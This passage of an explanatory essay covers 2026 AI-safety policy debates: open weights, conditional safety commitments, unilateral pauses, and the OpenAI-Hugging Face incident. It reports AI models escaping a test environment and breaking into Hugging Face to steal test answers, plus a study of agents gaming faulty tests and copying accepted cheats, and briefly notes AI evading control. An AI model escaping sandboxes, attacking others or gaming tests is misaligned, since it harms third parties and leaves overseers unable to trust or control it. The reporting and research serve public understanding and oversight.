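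Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He feared misuse, but his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*, reports that he rejected the idea that wider access automatically favours defenders over attackers, and thought testing should settle some of these disagreements.

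Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for export controls on chips, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the letter's signers had defended it as a normal technique. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Alexander points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's support for harmless ones may soon cover far fewer models than it seems to.

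Both sides agree that release is irreversible but disagree about whether it does more good than harm. Each also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Mandatory testing would directly address over-optimism by replacing the developer's own estimate of the danger with someone else's. But an American test would not bind a Chinese developer that was willing to lose American customers, and criminals could still download the weights from a server abroad.

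Alexander is neutral about open weights and would rather wait. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and perhaps for a small biological attack. Governments would then ban the models before anything much worse happened, he thinks. He would save political effort for the danger of AI escaping human control, because a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid giving a warning.

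A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave existing copies in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore requires the first harmful model to be only slightly dangerous. The main risk, as he acknowledges, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after AI makes them twice as effective but before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

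Moonshot has since shown some restraint, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A developer can sincerely worry about misuse and still make a capability available to everybody. Moonshot published the weights in November, and other people can now train the model further on whatever they like.

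### Promises that depend on rivals

Several leading developers have written safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had contained a similar provision since 2024.

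The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a rival has already published a model that can help criminals break into computers, a second model with the same ability may add little harm, and strict safeguards on it would mostly inconvenience honest users.

The idea that the least cautious developer sets the risk works much less well for accidents, because each developer's accident is a separate danger. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 3% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 22%. If the careful developer relaxes to match the careless one, it rises to 36%. In the earlier example of ten firms, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 41% to 89% if the other nine all adopted the boldest firm's limit.

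Policies of this kind can therefore spread one developer's low standard to the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival keeps safeguards from collapsing completely, but being slightly safer than the least cautious developer is a weak standard. A developer could also lower its safeguards because it misjudged a rival. The French physicists of 1939 thought they had more competitors than they did, and an AI company has to judge its competitors' safeguards largely from outside.

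Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its original 2023 policy had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports that in June the company warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, but also called for a way to pause if AI improved faster than society could manage. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

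Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The only safeguard is then the company's own judgement, which would fail if it were too optimistic. Unlike a general willingness to stop, a commitment made in advance, with conditions that outsiders can check, would protect against that error.

### Should one company stop alone?

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By that definition, SURA's supporters think that a safety-minded AI company must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue, that safety-minded employees should resign whatever their role, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI whether or not others do.

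Alexander supports a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the companies most concerned about safety stay ahead, agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. If those companies stopped now, they would have no lead to use. Decker (2026) takes the same side in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that precautions are expensive, that a company needs a lead to take them, and that if the leader paused, the trailing companies would catch up and take greater risks.

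This argument is about a race, so correcting for over-optimism would not settle it. Even a company that estimated the danger perfectly could believe that dropping out would make things worse.

The unilateralist's curse affects founders' earlier judgement that their company is one of the careful ones and does more good than harm by taking part. Several groups of founders can each make that judgement, and the most optimistic will act on it. Their company then becomes one of the rivals that the others cite as a reason to continue. Amodei believes that Anthropic reduces the overall danger by setting an example that others copy, which he calls the Race to the Top. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also accelerates the field.

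Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts in practice to the cruder view that America should simply win the race, because under both, people who consider themselves the good side should build powerful AI before the bad side can. Buterin prefers a rule that would make the world better if everyone followed it. The principle of conformity is similar, since it requires people to consider what would happen if everyone in their situation did the same. Plan C would permit every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals to race.

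Alexander replied that he also favours bargaining. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. So the disagreement is mainly about what a company should do in the meantime.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a middle course in which one leading company announces that it has stopped research on more capable models, and resumes if the others don't follow. The company would keep its staff and move them to safety research and products. It could define the pause to suit its own projects and teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition for the whole industry. The company would limit its losses and learn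 whether its rivals would also pause, which it can now only guess.

How good a gamble this is depends on the company's lead. Suppose a company with a one-month lead pauses for a month. If nobody follows, it loses its lead, but if the others follow, everyone pauses for a year. If a month of shared pause is worth as much as a month of lead, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 8%. With a six-month lead and a six-month pause, the chance must exceed 33%. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, the company has little to lose from a conditional pause, but also little lead time to use for safety work under Plan C.

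A company with a short lead loses little by pausing, but its rivals are no more likely to join the pause. Irving also warns that a company may find a conditional pause harder to adopt than a simple one, because it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others were responding. If it decided wrongly, it might resume just before they joined, or wait while they overtook it.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the two approaches. He agrees that a full unilateral stop could damage Plan C, but tentatively expects moderate versions to help even under Plan C. For example, people who resign and explain why can draw attention to the danger while the company they left carries on.

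The same problem recurs between countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. If every American company agreed to stop, the developer that set the risk might be Chinese.

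### What the Hugging Face incident changed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI system had broken into some of its computers, but it did not yet know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models were responsible, PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of unreleased models with their safeguards switched off. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that a model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

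The public learned of the incident because Hugging Face, the victim, reported it five days before OpenAI, the company responsible, came forward. If the models had attacked a target that never noticed, the public would have depended on OpenAI to detect and disclose the incident. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Even so, Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). It was sudden and public enough to be a focusing event, and it involved a leading AI company doing a common kind of work. Anthropic and Google had helped run the same set of hacking tests on their own models.

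OpenAI made the most concrete changes. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, according to Axios. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed:

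- Frontier training runs have no live internet access.
- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.
- The company must make an evidence-based argument that its precautions are sufficient, known as a safety case.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in October that the monitoring OpenAI had used in July had gaps, and that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

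These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work for a week or two. They are poor evidence about Irving's proposal, because OpenAI was repairing its own systems and had not asked anyone else to pause too.

The new rules also bind only OpenAI. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 41%. It falls only to 38% if one developer halves its risk, but to 23% if all five do.

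In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the OAI-HF accident, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act "as if OAI-HF had happened to them". American nuclear companies responded that way to Three Mile Island, but AI companies have less reason to, since they compete for customers and may gain from a rival's disgrace.

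His essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders could verify the companies' promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with such evaluators. That step makes the company easier to check but doesn't require it to slow down.

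The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had raised that concern on 28 July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, but in June, before the incident, Anthropic had already called for a way to pause. The accident probably increased support for ideas that people in the industry already held.

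Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. A limit on speed could protect the leader's position even if the leader proposed it sincerely.

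In November Amodei outlined possible legislation that would answer part of Karpf's objection by giving governments the final say. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

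By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of this, nor had it passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much stricter bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The White House has acted in two ways that create no legal obligations for American developers. It has published an accord that, according to Amodei, advocates steps like his across the industry, and it has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

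Some formal control existed before July. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. The federal government's most forceful action of the year also came before the accident. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

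Alexander cites the Hugging Face incident, the September 11 attacks and Covid-19 as evidence that governments react once a danger becomes visible. After nearly five months, the reaction to the Hugging Face incident has been mostly company policies and proposals. Five months is a short time for legislation, and the incident did little damage, but no new law yet requires developers to respond to it.

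### One cheat among many agents

Amodei described the Hugging Face attackers as a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps) working as a "fanatically devoted collective". Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, where each can see the others' work. One agent in such a team may be more permissive than the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether that agent's behaviour spreads to the others.

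Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test cases. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting a correct program that failed the test, or it could cheat by making its program pass.

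When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In later experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic system had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

One accepted cheat in the record was often enough to lead other agents to cheat, although the models differed. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated in an experiment for each number of accepted cheats.

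| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another research team found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

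Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a large team is likely to produce one on its own. If each of sixteen agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69%. Agents cheated more often when told that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not told and saw an empty record.

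The cheat seems to spread both because the example gives agents a method that works and because the cheat was approved. When agents saw a teammate's cheat with no label and no information about acceptance, 54 of 84 copied it. With both the label and the information, 81 of 84 copied it, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. Adding a line to tell agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

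In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed on the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would work better.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In another experiment, where the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

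Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the programs of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. There were no labels, so example alone was enough to spread cheating, though most agents still did not cheat.

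It is less clear whether the agents acquired a lasting norm. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem. In a different experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Cheating seems to depend on what the agent can currently see, so removing the example may restore good behaviour more easily than it would among people who had come to see cheating as normal.

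One person who defies a norm usually has little effect on it, but a single example was enough to sway most of Vaid's agents. In Granovetter's threshold model, many of them would follow one bold member, so an outlier's practice could quickly become typical.

Unlike the AI agents, a company that copies a rival's risky release has lawyers, investors and a reputation to consider. The agents also faced a test they could not pass honestly, which made cheating unusually attractive. A company under strong commercial pressure may be in a similar position if a rival wins customers by skipping a precaution and no regulator objects. If companies respond to acceptance as the agents did, critics would have the most influence before the first such release succeeds, and a regulator could weaken the example later by publicly reversing its approval. Vaid's experiments are a reason to investigate this, but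 they provide no direct evidence that companies behave that way.
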